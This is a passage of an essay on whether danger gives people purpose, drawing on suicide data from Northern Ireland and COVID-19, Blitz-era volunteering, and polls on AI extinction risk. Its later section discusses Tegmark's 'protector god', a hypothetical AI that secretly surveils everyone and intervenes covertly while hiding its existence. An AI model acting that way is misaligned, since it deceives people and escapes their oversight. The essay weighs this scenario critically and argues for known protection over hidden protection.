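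Harm to the children of the 1970s cannot easily explain more recent deaths either. O'Neill and O'Connor's review, which covers research up to March 2019, puts the highest male suicide rate at 56.1 per 100,000, among men aged 35 to 39. Men of that age in the late 2010s were born around 1980, after the worst violence. If the risk had stayed with Tomlinson's generation, the peak should have moved into the forties and fifties by then. The figure predates the official revision, and removing drug deaths might lower it. But the revised data for 2024 also fit this explanation poorly. Officials registered the suicides of 230 men that year, and 151 of them, about two thirds, were under 50, so they had been toddlers or not yet born in 1977.

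One possible answer is that parents passed the harm on. O'Neill told McKee that people who have been through something awful relate differently to their children, who may suffer even if they never hear the stories. A survey of schoolchildren found that those exposed to the Troubles were more likely to harm themselves, but the link disappeared when researchers allowed for drug use, anxiety, childhood adversity and low self-esteem. Those problems might be how the harm passes from parent to child, or they might have nothing to do with the conflict.

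### Poverty, drinking and isolation

Poverty helps explain where people die by suicide. Belfast Media's *Review of suicide rates show a decline* gives revised rates of 19.7 per 100,000 in the most deprived areas and 10.8 in the least deprived. Poverty doesn't explain the rise after 1998 nearly as well, because these areas were already poor. Employment reached record levels between 1998 and 2007, and unemployment was below the UK average. Full employment may have lowered suicide rates during the world wars, but in Northern Ireland suicide rose while work became easier to find.

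Rising alcohol use fits the timing better. The share of men drinking more than the recommended amount rose from 9 percent in 1986 to 19 percent in 2000, and the share of women from 3 to 9 percent. In an analysis of more than 1,600 suicides and undetermined deaths between 2005 and 2011, O'Neill and O'Connor report evidence of alcohol at the time of death in 56 percent of cases. However, drinking was already increasing during the conflict, and some people may have drunk more because of what they had lived through. If so, alcohol would be one of the ways the violence harmed them rather than an alternative explanation.

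The trend in illegal drug use is less clear. Police had more time for drug crime after the ceasefires, so seizures and arrests would have risen even if use had not. One review found no evidence of a sudden surge, while a later one concluded that use had increased. Drug-related deaths certainly affected the official suicide figures, since they were the main reason for the growth in deaths of undetermined intent.

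If peace had weakened people's bonds, we would expect more isolation, especially among people who died by suicide. The evidence for this is thin. In the 2001 health survey, poor mental health was significantly related to lack of support, but not to living alone or having few social contacts. Among people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide in Northern Ireland between 1997 and 2002, about a third had lived alone, a smaller share than in England and Wales. These findings do not compare isolation before and after the agreement, so they cannot show whether it increased.

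In general surveys of distress in the 1980s, a slightly smaller share of people in Northern Ireland than in Britain had scores that suggested a mental health problem. By 2001, Northern Ireland's share was 21 percent, compared with about 15 percent in England and Scotland. This change fits both main explanations. Wartime closeness may have protected people until it faded, or the harm may have taken time to appear. People may also have become more willing to admit distress after the conflict ended.

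### Other countries after war

Records from the former Yugoslavia do not show a consistent rise in suicide after peace. Croatia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, but its suicide rate declined gradually from the mid-1980s and was 19.6 per 100,000 in 2004. In Serbia and Montenegro, suicide rates were high during the wars of the early 1990s and the NATO bombing of 1999, although Durkheim's theory would suggest low rates in those periods.

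O'Neill and O'Connor report that psychological harm in Bosnia lasted for many years after the war, but that suicide among children and adolescents fell once the war ended. By contrast, Queen's University Belfast's *Suicide Prevention Policy and Practice in Northern Ireland* associates conflict in the Balkans and elsewhere with higher suicide rates among young people. The two accounts may concern different places or age groups.

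After Tomlinson presented his findings at an international conference, people from other countries that had been through conflict told him they had seen the same thing but had no good data to support it. Wars often destroy the offices that would count suicides. Northern Ireland's state kept working throughout the Troubles, so its records, though flawed, are among the best available for studying what happens when a long danger ends.

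## Whether threats to all of humanity give people purpose

A superintelligent protector would matter most for civilizational risks, the risks of an event that would end humanity or permanently wreck its civilization, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI that turned against people. People in Belfast, London and Sarajevo could hear the danger they were in, but no civilizational catastrophe has happened, and most people give the possibility little thought. If these risks don't give people purpose now, a protector who removed them wouldn't take any away.

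### How civilizational risk differs from an air raid

| | Air raids on London, 1940–41 | COVID-19 in 2020 | Civilizational risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see it? | Yes | The virus no, its effects yes | Mostly not |
| Is it sudden or standing? | Sudden, then nightly for months | Sudden, then in waves | Standing, for decades |
| How far does it reach? | A city | The world | The world |
| Is it happening? | Yes | Yes | It is only possible |
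| Do ordinary people have something to do? | Yes, as wardens, rescuers and firefighters | Some, such as shopping for neighbours | Very little |

A worldwide danger meets some of Baehr's conditions for a "community of fate" better than a flood does, because it lasts and threatens everyone, and nobody can flee. But it rarely feels close, and few people have the means to do anything about it.

People who can't see a danger may disagree about whether it exists, as has happened in contaminated towns. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous may have no sense of common fate. Climate change is a partial exception, because floods and heatwaves make it visible and households can cut their own emissions, even if the effect is small.

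Nuclear weapons have threatened cities since 1945, and few people can stay alert to a danger for eighty years. For most people, civilizational risk is like the prospect of bombing in 1939, which Titmuss thought left people lonely and with nothing to do.

It is hard to say how many people work on preventing disasters that threaten all of humanity, since the count depends on whether it includes, say, every vaccine researcher. But even a million would be only about one person in 8,000. By comparison, Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023), in *‘All together now’*, put the membership of Britain's COVID-19 mutual aid groups at about three million in the spring of 2020, or roughly one resident in 22. An arms inspector or a biosecurity researcher might well lose a purpose if a protector took over, but most people don't have jobs like these.

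### Suicide during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 is the closest recent case of a danger that reached the whole world, though it was never likely to end civilization. *Suicides in the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that suicides usually fall during the acute phase of a crisis, and that the main explanation is still Durkheim's, which is social integration.

Suicide fell in many places early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Pirkis, Gunnell and colleagues, in *Suicide numbers during the first 9-15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared official figures from 33 countries with earlier trends. Most of the countries and regions showed no sign of extra suicides, and numbers were more often lower than expected than higher. Lantos and Nyári (2024), in *The impact of the first year of COVID-19 pandemic on suicides*, found that rates did not rise between 2019 and 2020 in almost two-thirds of 27 countries linked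 to the European Union.

If shared danger had caused the falls in suicide, we would expect larger falls where the virus killed more people. Pirkis and colleagues found that COVID-19 death rates did not explain the differences between countries, and neither did the strictness of restrictions or the level of economic support, though they had too few countries to rule out a weak relationship. A comparison within Norway gave a similar result. According to *Suicide trends in Norway during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, suicide rates in the capital region did not change much, although infections there were high and restrictions tight throughout the year.

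The fall in the US suicide rate began too early for the pandemic to explain all of it. CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* gives rates of 14.2 per 100,000 in 2018, 13.9 in 2019, 13.5 in 2020 and 14.1 in 2021. AFSP's *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable, Rates Decrease Across Most Racial Groups* (2026) reports a fall from 14.1 in 2023 to 13.7 in 2024. That matches the fall between 2019 and 2020, so a change of this size evidently doesn't require a new emergency.

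Whether South Korea had fewer suicides than expected during the COVID-19 pandemic depends on the model used to forecast them. *Excess suicide attributable to the COVID-19 pandemic and social disparities* found 9.5 percent fewer than expected and suggested a "honeymoon effect", a temporary closeness in the face of an outside threat. Ryu, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in suicide deaths before and after the COVID-19 outbreak in Korea*, used a different model and found that the 2020 total was close to their projection, with more suicides than expected among women and people under 34.

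*Suicide rates in Germany in lockdown and non-lockdown phases* (Elsner, Mergl and colleagues, 2025) uses Germany's weekly records to compare suicides with the number expected from the trend of the previous ten years. There were 2,837 suicides during the two national lockdowns, 5 percent fewer than expected, and 13,419 outside them, 3.5 percent more than expected. Over the whole period, from March 2020 to the end of 2021, suicide was slightly more common than expected.

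Elsner and colleagues suspect that lockdowns postponed some suicides, because families who were at home all day could keep a closer eye on a relative at risk until the restrictions ended. Postponement can't fully explain the figures, though. There were about 157 fewer suicides than expected during lockdowns and 458 more outside them, so even if all 157 had only been delayed, about 300 extra deaths would remain. Solidarity could also have been stronger during lockdowns, when infections were high. The German figures don't show whether solidarity or family supervision lowered suicides in those periods, but supervision could have done so without any sense of common purpose.

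Japan is the clearest case against a lasting benefit. Suicides there were below the expected number in April and May 2020 and then rose well above it. *COVID-19 and suicide in Japan from March 2020 to February 2023* (Batista, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 10,800 extra suicides over three years. The researchers predicted how many suicides there would have been without the pandemic, using earlier trends and unemployment forecasts that banks and research institutes had made before it began. Their estimate ranges from about 6,300 to 12,900 depending on which earlier years they use, because suicide had been declining for a decade and they have to assume how fast the decline would have continued.

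Women had accounted for about 30 percent of Japanese suicides before the pandemic, but they made up half of the extra deaths. The rise in unemployment explains less than a tenth of all the extra deaths. Batista and colleagues mention loneliness and domestic violence among the possible causes but did not test them. Loneliness would fit because a pandemic, unusually, requires people to protect one another by staying apart. So COVID-19 may be a poor guide to a worldwide danger that let people gather.

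*Have Deaths of Despair Risen during the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a review of 40 studies of suicide, found that suicides fell or did not change in almost every developed country, except Japan in the later months. Most of this research covers only the first year or so of the pandemic. It is good evidence that a frightening worldwide event need not raise suicide at once, but it gives little support to the idea that the danger itself protected people, since the declines did not track the death toll and some had begun before the virus arrived.

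### Mutual aid and its decline

When the British government told people to stay at home in March 2020, thousands of local groups formed to shop for neighbours, collect prescriptions and walk dogs. In *Tracking the nature and trajectory of social support*, Ntontis, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues (2022) followed 105 of these groups on Facebook, with about 83,000 members in total, and counted the posts that offered or asked for help.

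| Week in 2020 | Posts offering or requesting support |
|---|---|
| Second week of March | 290 |
| Third week of March | 7,916 |
| Fourth week of March | 8,073 |
| First week of April | 3,913 |
| Fourth week of April | 2,332 |
| Fourth week of August | 451 |
| Third week of October | 408 |
| Fourth week of October | 858 |
| First week of December | 197 |

Fritz believed that disaster communities fade because people no longer have a persistent threat to face together. Floods and earthquakes can't test this well because the danger passes, but the pandemic returned in the autumn. Posts doubled in late October, around the time of a second lockdown, but only to about a tenth of their March level. Death rates suggest that the first wave was at least as large as the autumn one, so lower danger may explain part of the difference, though it could hardly explain a drop of nine-tenths.

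People may also have had less need to post, since a man who found someone to do his shopping in March could phone her in October. Even so, when the danger returned, public activity stayed far below its first burst.

At the height of the first wave, these groups had 4,429 offers of help and 2,391 requests. Cocking and colleagues add that more than 750,000 people answered a call to help the National Health Service, which never used many of them. Many people wanted something to do and could not find it, even in an emergency that affected everyone.

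People who found a way to help often valued it. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* cites interviews in which people involved in mutual aid described better relationships, more control over their lives and a greater sense of purpose. Cocking and colleagues interviewed 17 helpers in south-east England, one of whom had moved house just before the lockdown and soon knew almost everyone on the street by name. People who enjoyed helping were probably more willing to talk about it, and the researchers found some participants through personal contacts. Still, this is one of the few cases in which people described a sense of purpose during a worldwide danger. They found it in helping people on their own street, for example by carrying shopping, and some of those neighbours would still need help if a protector prevented pandemics.

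The Young Foundation's *Neighbourhood groups are here to stay, finds the campaign for community power* reports that 41 percent of the Facebook groups formed in March 2020 were still active 25 months later. Many had turned to community kitchens, skills exchanges and even housebuilding. The figure comes from a campaign for a law to give such groups more power, so the campaigners had a reason to define "active" generously. But the figure is compatible with the fall in posts, because a group can stop delivering prescriptions and start cooking meals. Danger seems to have brought the neighbours in these groups together, but they did not need it to continue.

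### One humanity or many nations

A threat to everyone might make people think of all humanity as "us". The psychologist Hanna Zagefka tested part of this idea in two surveys of 250 British adults each, in October and November 2020. *Prosociality during COVID‐19* reports that most respondents agreed with statements such as "The British fate is interlinked with that of other countries". Their sense of global common fate averaged 4.3 out of 5 in the first survey and 3.9 in the second.

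People who scored higher on belief in a common fate were more likely to identify with all of humanity, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.31. They were also a little more willing to donate to COVID-19 victims in China and Syria, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.15, so this belief accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in willingness to give. Some of the statements used to measure the belief were about what people ought to do ("We need to address coronavirus as a global community"), so a generous person might have agreed with them without feeling any common fate.

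Zagefka also asked people whether the British should "rally round the flag" when threatened from outside. Those who agreed were slightly more willing to help British victims and less willing to help foreign ones. The pandemic could therefore support solidarity with all of humanity in some people, but mainly with their compatriots in others. British politicians at the time appealed far more often to the nation than to the world.

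These surveys measured how generous people intended to be at a single moment, not whether they felt a sense of purpose. But they make it doubtful that a threat to humanity automatically gives people a common cause. Humanity as a whole has much less to draw on than nations, which already have flags, anthems and memories of past wars.

### People who think extinction is likely

Opinion polls can help check whether people who believe in a civilizational risk treat it as a cause. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the survey, 27 percent thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 percent of voters were in both groups, so a quarter thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top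 two.

A London air-raid warden in 1940 who thought a raid was likely would have ranked it among her main concerns that evening. Voters may rank AI lower because extinction seems far off, because they don't think politicians can prevent it, or because they don't fully believe what they told the interviewer. The poll doesn't show which of these reasons apply, and only the second is a form of helplessness.

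Belief in other dangers is even more common. In a YouGov poll, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 67 percent thought the same of a world war. If perceiving a danger were enough to give people purpose, these threats would give it to most of the country.

People seem more willing to act on threats to their daily lives than on threats to all of humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. One possible reason it gives is that people avoid thinking about death, and another is that they can't connect extinction to anything in their own experience. A survey of Americans by the AI company Anthropic, summarized in The Decoder's *Over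 half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, found a similar order. Job loss worried 64 percent of respondents and the loss of independent thinking worried 56 percent, while an AI that destroys civilization came last at 27 percent.

Poll answers also depend on how the question is worded. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That is far more than the share of American voters who put it in their top two issues, but the question covered every worry about AI, not only human extinction.

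None of these polls included a question on whether worry made people's lives feel more meaningful or more hopeless. Some people surely find meaning in campaigning against nuclear weapons or for action on climate change. Many more believe in a danger and do nothing about it, and these figures give no evidence that they have a purpose they could lose if the danger were removed.

### Losing one task or losing all of them

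A different worry is that a system able to protect civilization could probably do everything else too. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the end of paid work, which Bostrom thinks people could handle by learning to use leisure well. Under deep redundancy, even private efforts lose their point. There would be no practical reason to exercise if tiny machines could train your muscles while you slept, or to study if an AI could put the knowledge directly into your brain.

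Ending civilizational risk would be a much smaller change than either of these. If a protector prevented only nuclear war and engineered pandemics, nurses would still have patients and parents would still have children to bring up. People have lost tasks at least this large before. Lederman recounts a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. Hunting occupied many of those people for much of their lives, whereas very few people now spend their days preventing the end of civilization.

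Lederman also quotes Bill Gates, who wondered what purpose humans would have if they had solved hunger and disease and "the world kept getting more peaceful". Gates groups peace with the end of all large problems. The same superintelligence might bring both, but people could in principle have peace while other large problems remained. They might ask an AI to guard them against catastrophe and keep teaching, nursing and research for themselves. They might not stick to that, though, since someone with a sick child will want the best doctor available, even if that doctor is an AI.

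Bostrom thinks life could still be very good even if there were no tasks left for people to do. He expects intense pleasure and beauty, along with "artificial purpose", meaning challenges that an AI designs for people. Critics can reply that taking on these challenges would be no better than bringing groceries to a neighbour who accepts them out of kindness. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could no longer do if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

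Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Book Review* describes Bostrom's further suggestions for people who find this too easy. One person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a real reason to climb. People could also keep religious rites or carry out a dead grandmother's last wish, because no machine can do those things for them. The reviewer finds the first idea gimmicky and doubts that sport would stay exciting once science could predict each athlete's results. Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so he can't show that pleasure makes up for a shortage of meaning.

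These are serious problems for a world in which machines do everything, but they are not a reason to keep the risk of nuclear war. If machines also did all the work of preventing the war, people would be just as idle with the risk as without it.

### Why people may need humanity to have a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued, in effect, that safety would add meaning to people's lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that many of their projects would still seem pointless. A scientist might see no reason to keep looking for a cancer treatment that will take forty years to develop, and people might hesitate to have children or work for political reforms.

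Scheffler then considers a case without violence, in which everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, and the last people die peacefully of old age. He thinks apathy and despair would still spread. He concludes that people rely more than they realize on strangers who are not yet born, because the point of much of what they do depends on human history continuing after them.

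If Scheffler is right, civilizational risk undermines people's sense of purpose. Anyone who thinks humanity may end this century has some reason to doubt the value of long projects, and a protector who secured the future would remove that reason. How much this helped would depend on how certain people had been of disaster. Scheffler's asteroid is sure to hit, but a one percent chance of disaster leaves a cancer researcher with nearly all of her reasons to carry on.

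Scheffler's argument rests on how people would probably react, which nobody has been able to test. The American voters who think extinction likely offer a rough check. They make up more than a quarter of the electorate, so we would expect to have noticed if they had lost interest in long projects. Perhaps they don't fully believe in the danger or haven't considered what it means for their own work. Or most projects may depend less on humanity having a future than he supposes. But his argument is compatible with the claim that danger gives purpose, because a few people may gain a cause from the risk while others, who can do nothing about it, find that their efforts seem less worthwhile.

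### William James's army against nature

In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the philosopher and psychologist William James (1910) worried about what peace would do to people. He was a pacifist, but he thought other pacifists misunderstood their opponents. In his view, militarists already knew that war was horrible and expensive. They feared a soft world with no use for courage, and better wages and shorter hours did not ease that fear.

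James agreed with defenders of war that courage, discipline and the willingness to give up private interests will always be valuable, and that a lasting peace would have to preserve them. He denied that only an enemy could produce these virtues. He thought soldiers are proud because they belong to a group that needs their service, and that people could learn to feel the same pride in other kinds of service.

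James therefore proposed to conscript all young people for several years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would mine coal, crew fishing boats in December, build roads and tunnels, and wash dishes. He thought this would also be fairer, because some people did nothing but hard labour all their lives while others never did any. Under his scheme everyone would do a share and then stop. He was thinking mainly of men, and expected them to come back as better husbands and fathers.

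*William James' wars against war* (Waging Nonviolence, 2010) compares James's proposal to the Peace Corps, the American programme that sends volunteers to work abroad. But the Peace Corps takes only a few thousand volunteers at a time, and James wanted to draft a generation. The Civilian Conservation Corps came closer, putting about three million young American men to work on forests, parks and roads between 1933 and 1942. Those men joined during the Depression, when they badly needed jobs, so wages and regular meals could explain much of any benefit.

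Neither programme enlisted a whole society, so neither shows that a whole society can replace the purpose people find in war. There is better evidence for smaller substitutes. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* cites a meta-analysis in which volunteers had greater well-being, greater life satisfaction and less depression, though happier people may be more likely to volunteer. Students also grew closer through a demonstration that involved no danger, and useful work seems to have sustained British civilians better than the bombing did.

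James's conscripts would take pride in their work because the country needed coal and fish. He could not have foreseen that machines might do all of it better. If they could, mining would become an elaborate exercise, and the young people doing it would know that. His plan would work for a society that had a protector against catastrophe but still needed human labour. In Bostrom's post-instrumental world, it would be one more artificial purpose.

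### Weighing lost purpose against lives

James observed that hardly any Americans of his time would have voted to erase their Civil War from history and put a peaceful settlement in its place, because they treasured the memory of what people had done in it. Yet none would have voted to start another war to gain a similar memory. People can value what a danger gave them and still refuse to create a new one. Leaving a preventable danger in place is not quite the same as creating it, but people would die in either case.

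If a danger has one chance in a thousand each year of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, that amounts to an average of 8.2 million deaths a year. A generous assumption is that living with the danger lowers suicide worldwide by 15 percent, about as much as it fell on average in the nations that fought in the First World War. At the global rate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people, that would save around 110,000 lives a year. The lives saved would match or exceed the average deaths only if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 75,000 a year or lower.

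Comparing risks by suicides alone leaves out most of what might be lost, because purpose also matters to people who would never die by suicide. If safety made every life one percent worse by reducing people's sense of purpose, whether it was worthwhile would depend on the size of the risk it removed. Over a century, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 would destroy about 5 percent of all the years people could expect to live, a greater loss than the lost purpose. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would destroy only about 0.05 percent, a smaller loss. Some small gains in safety would therefore not be worth the loss of purpose. These estimates leave out the generations who would never be born, and anyone who counts them will consider even a tiny risk much worse.

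Even if the loss of purpose were larger, people could not justify keeping the danger without first showing that nothing else could supply that purpose. Lederman thinks that love, friendship and art could more than make up for the end of all needed work, a far bigger loss than the end of civilizational risk. He may be too hopeful about people like himself, and he admits that he might not adapt. But even spending a great deal to help people who could not adapt would make more sense than leaving everyone exposed to extinction for their sake.

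Some people may want real risk no matter what else they are offered. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, Bostrom briefly suggests zones without any protection, where a climber who falls can die. A climber who enters such a zone accepts the danger for himself, whereas a civilization that kept the risk of nuclear war would impose it on infants and on everyone who would rather be safe. The review notes that even the climber's case is hard, because he may change his mind at the bottom of a crevasse and call for help.

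## Whether it matters that people know they are protected

A protector could prevent a nuclear war without telling anyone. Such hidden protection can seem like a way to keep people safe while preserving the purpose that danger may give them.

### Tegmark's protector god

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a "protector god", an AI that watches everything people do and intervenes only in ways too small for them to notice. If it had existed in the 1930s, he writes, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way people would put down to luck, and it could give them ideas for useful technologies in their sleep. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark says it hides because people are happier when they feel in control of their own future.

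The protector god is one of 12 possible futures in the book that *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes. Another is the "benevolent dictator", an AI that openly runs the world. Most people living under it find their lives fulfilling, but many come to feel that life is pleasant yet meaningless because they know that none of their challenges are real.

Comparing these two futures makes secrecy look more valuable than it is, because the benevolent dictator not only prevents catastrophes but also produces all the goods anyone needs and has already made every discovery. A closer comparison is the "Nanny AI" proposed by the researcher Ben Goertzel, which Tegmark describes as similar to the protector god except that it doesn't hide.

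### Being in danger and believing it

People can be in danger without knowing it, and they can be safe and afraid.

| | People believe they are in danger | People believe they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Danger present | London in the Blitz; Sarajevo under siege | London on 7 September 1944, the day before the first V2 rocket |
| Danger absent | Hawaii during the false missile alert of 2018; hidden protection | Known protection; roughly, Northern Ireland after a peace that everyone knew of |

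The countries that stayed neutral in the First World War are hard to classify, because they would belong with Hawaii only if their people expected an attack, which no one measured. People can also be unsure whether they are protected. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, many people doubt that the god exists, so others presumably suspect that it does. Those who suspect it may worry less about war without feeling entirely safe.

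### What people will pay to avoid a loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment on how much people will give up to avoid a shared loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, they risk losing all the money they have left. Milinski's team told some groups that this risk was 90 percent, others 50 percent and others 10 percent.

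A fair share of €120 is €20, so if everyone pays it, each player keeps €20 of their €40. If nobody pays, each player may lose the full €40. When the risk is 90 percent, each keeps an average of 0.1 × €40 = €4.

| Risk of loss | Player keeps if everyone pays €20 | Average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

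Groups succeeded more often when they believed the risk was higher. But even at a 90 percent risk, when paying was clearly worthwhile, half of them failed. One likely reason is that each player does best if the others pay more. If five players give €24 each, the sixth can give nothing and still keep all €40.

The players could lose their money only after the last round, so what they paid was a response to the risk the researchers had announced, not to the actual danger. If the researchers had announced a 90 percent risk but secretly made sure that nobody would lose, the players would presumably have paid just as much. Hidden protection would likewise leave people's collective efforts unchanged for as long as they believed in the danger.

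Players might stop paying if they merely suspected that they were protected. Suppose they hear that the risk of losing their money is 90 percent, but think there is an even chance that the researchers will let them keep it whatever happens. They then perceive a 45 percent risk. A player who pays nothing can expect to keep 0.55 × €40 = €22 on average, which is more than the €20 left after paying a full share. Similarly, if many people thought a protector god was about as likely as not to exist, they might stop working to prevent disasters.

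The game measured payments, and a player may pay out of prudence without feeling a sense of purpose. Real dangers are also vaguer than the one in the game. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a related experiment, found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made cooperation almost certain, but that cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the threshold was. Nobody knows exactly what would set off a nuclear war or make an AI uncontrollable, so people could believe in these dangers and still do little together to prevent them.

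### Hawaii's false alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack. Officials posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones. North Korea had been testing missiles, so many people found the warning plausible.

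*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) is based on media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 136 described doing something to protect themselves or others, such as looking for shelter, warning someone by phone or gathering their families. Seven did nothing because they thought nothing could be done. *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most of them looked for more information instead of taking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

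People turned to one another, but often to their own family and friends. These accounts describe nothing like the joint work that sustained British civilians in the Blitz, and 38 minutes was hardly long enough for any. The alert is better evidence of what happens when people learn that a danger was never real.

Of the people in Gissing and Avci's interviews who described their feelings on learning the truth, 23 said they were relieved, seven were concerned and seven were upset. Some people were also angry. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues studied 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. People expressed fear in both periods, but blame and mistrust of the authorities became themes only after the correction. They do not give the number of tweets on each theme, so it's unclear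 how common the anger was.

The fear did not end with the correction. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, in which some users' anxiety stayed high for at least two days. The British Psychological Society reports that the effect was strongest among people who had seemed least anxious beforehand. Some of that difference may be statistical, because people selected for unusually low anxiety tend to score higher later even if nothing happens to them.

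Respondents in the survey by DeYoung and colleagues said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false missile alarm may have damaged trust only in missile warnings. But Hawaii has had deadly tsunamis and never a missile attack, so people might have given the same answer before the false alarm.

### Saucepans and railings

Britain's wartime scrap drives separate felt purpose from real contribution. The danger was real, but people may have given up their metal for nothing.

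On 10 July 1940 the government asked the women of Britain for their aluminium pots and pans to make aircraft. Lady Reading, who led the Women's Voluntary Services, told radio listeners they could all have "the tiny thrill" of thinking that their own saucepan had become part of a fighter. By 27 July volunteers had collected more than 1,000 tons, according to the historian Henry Irving's *Recycling to Win the Battle of Britain* in History Today.

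Irving shows that there was a genuine worry about aluminium supplies behind the appeal, though later writers often dismissed it as a propaganda stunt. The fall of France had cut supply routes, and government statisticians feared that reserves would run out within a year. In December 1940 the chairman of the appeal committee said that more than half of the donated metal was already in finished aircraft (Evening Post, *NOW IN THE AIR*, 1940).

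He had an obvious reason to say so, and wartime claims about what the metal could do varied widely. In the same report, 500 tons of army pots were enough for 500 planes, whereas people described the public's 1,000 tons as equivalent to 60 fighters. A minister also denied in Parliament that the appeal meant the aircraft programme was in trouble (Hansard, 1940). The saucepans probably helped, but there is no good way to tell how much.

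Even less is known about the iron railings that workmen cut from parks and gardens. The London Gardens Trust's *So What Really Happened to our Railings?* says that the country had collected over a million tons of iron by September 1944, probably more than it could use. The often repeated claim that only 26 percent went into munitions comes from a 2010 article by John Farr in *Picture Postcard Monthly*. Another story, that barges dumped railings in the Thames Estuary, seems to go back to a 1984 newspaper letter whose writer had heard it from dockers, and no first-hand records support it. Much of the iron may have gone to waste, but nobody has shown that most of it did.

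In February 1942 a government survey asked 3,078 housewives about salvage. Irving (2019) reports in *‘We Want Everybody’s Salvage!’* that 94 percent were saving at least one kind of material, and 85 percent thought or hoped that it was being put to good use. He also describes a volunteer in London who caught a boy taking home a piece of silver paper and warned him that Britain might lose the war as a result. The boy apologized, and all the children danced around shouting that they were going to win. They plainly felt that they were helping, though one piece of silver paper can't have mattered.

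Adults could be harder to convince. Two days after the aluminium appeal began, the Ministry of Information reported that people had responded enthusiastically but were now complaining that shops still had plenty of aluminium for sale. The next day's report included a warning from Reading that this mistrust was affecting other government schemes. Hansard records that the ban on supplying new aluminium kitchenware came only on 26 October. When officials planned a second appeal in August, Lady Reading thought people would not trust the refuse collectors with their pans, and the government dropped the idea.

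These people knew there was a war, but they doubted that their saucepans made any difference to it. People under a hidden protector could come to doubt their own efforts in the same way. An arms inspector might notice that crises seem to end well whatever she does, and lose her sense of purpose long before she suspects that an AI is responsible.

However, work can fail at its stated aim and still be useful. Peter Thorsheim's *Waste into Weapons* describes how the recycling campaign also helped Britain maintain morale and secure billions of dollars in American aid. A donated pan may have helped in those ways even if it never became part of an aircraft.

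### A false task or a finished one

In the town whose engineers dammed the river in secret, the residents still fill sandbags every spring, and many of them look forward to it. Their work does nothing to keep the town dry. Because the residents don't know they are protected, the town also spends its money on flood walls while the school roof leaks, and one old man lies awake whenever it rains.

When people know they are protected, they lose one shared task, but their other tasks still need doing. If the engineers announce the dam, the evenings on the riverbank end, but the old man can sleep. The town can spend its money on the school, and anyone who helps mend the roof is doing useful work.

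The residents may never get around to the roof, and some may miss the river for years. That is a real risk, though many neighbourhood groups that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic did move on to other work. A better argument for secrecy is that the dam could fail, and residents who have filled sandbags every spring would know what to do. Their work therefore still makes a real contribution, as insurance. The town could get some of the same benefit from an open drill, just as office workers practise leaving a building that isn't on fire. People probably take drills less seriously than emergencies they believe are real, but the town would need far fewer drills.

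Work against a threat that a protector has already ruled out can also have useful side effects. Researchers preparing for an engineered pandemic that the protector would never allow might discover a treatment for ordinary flu. But they would probably do more good if they knew which diseases still threatened people.

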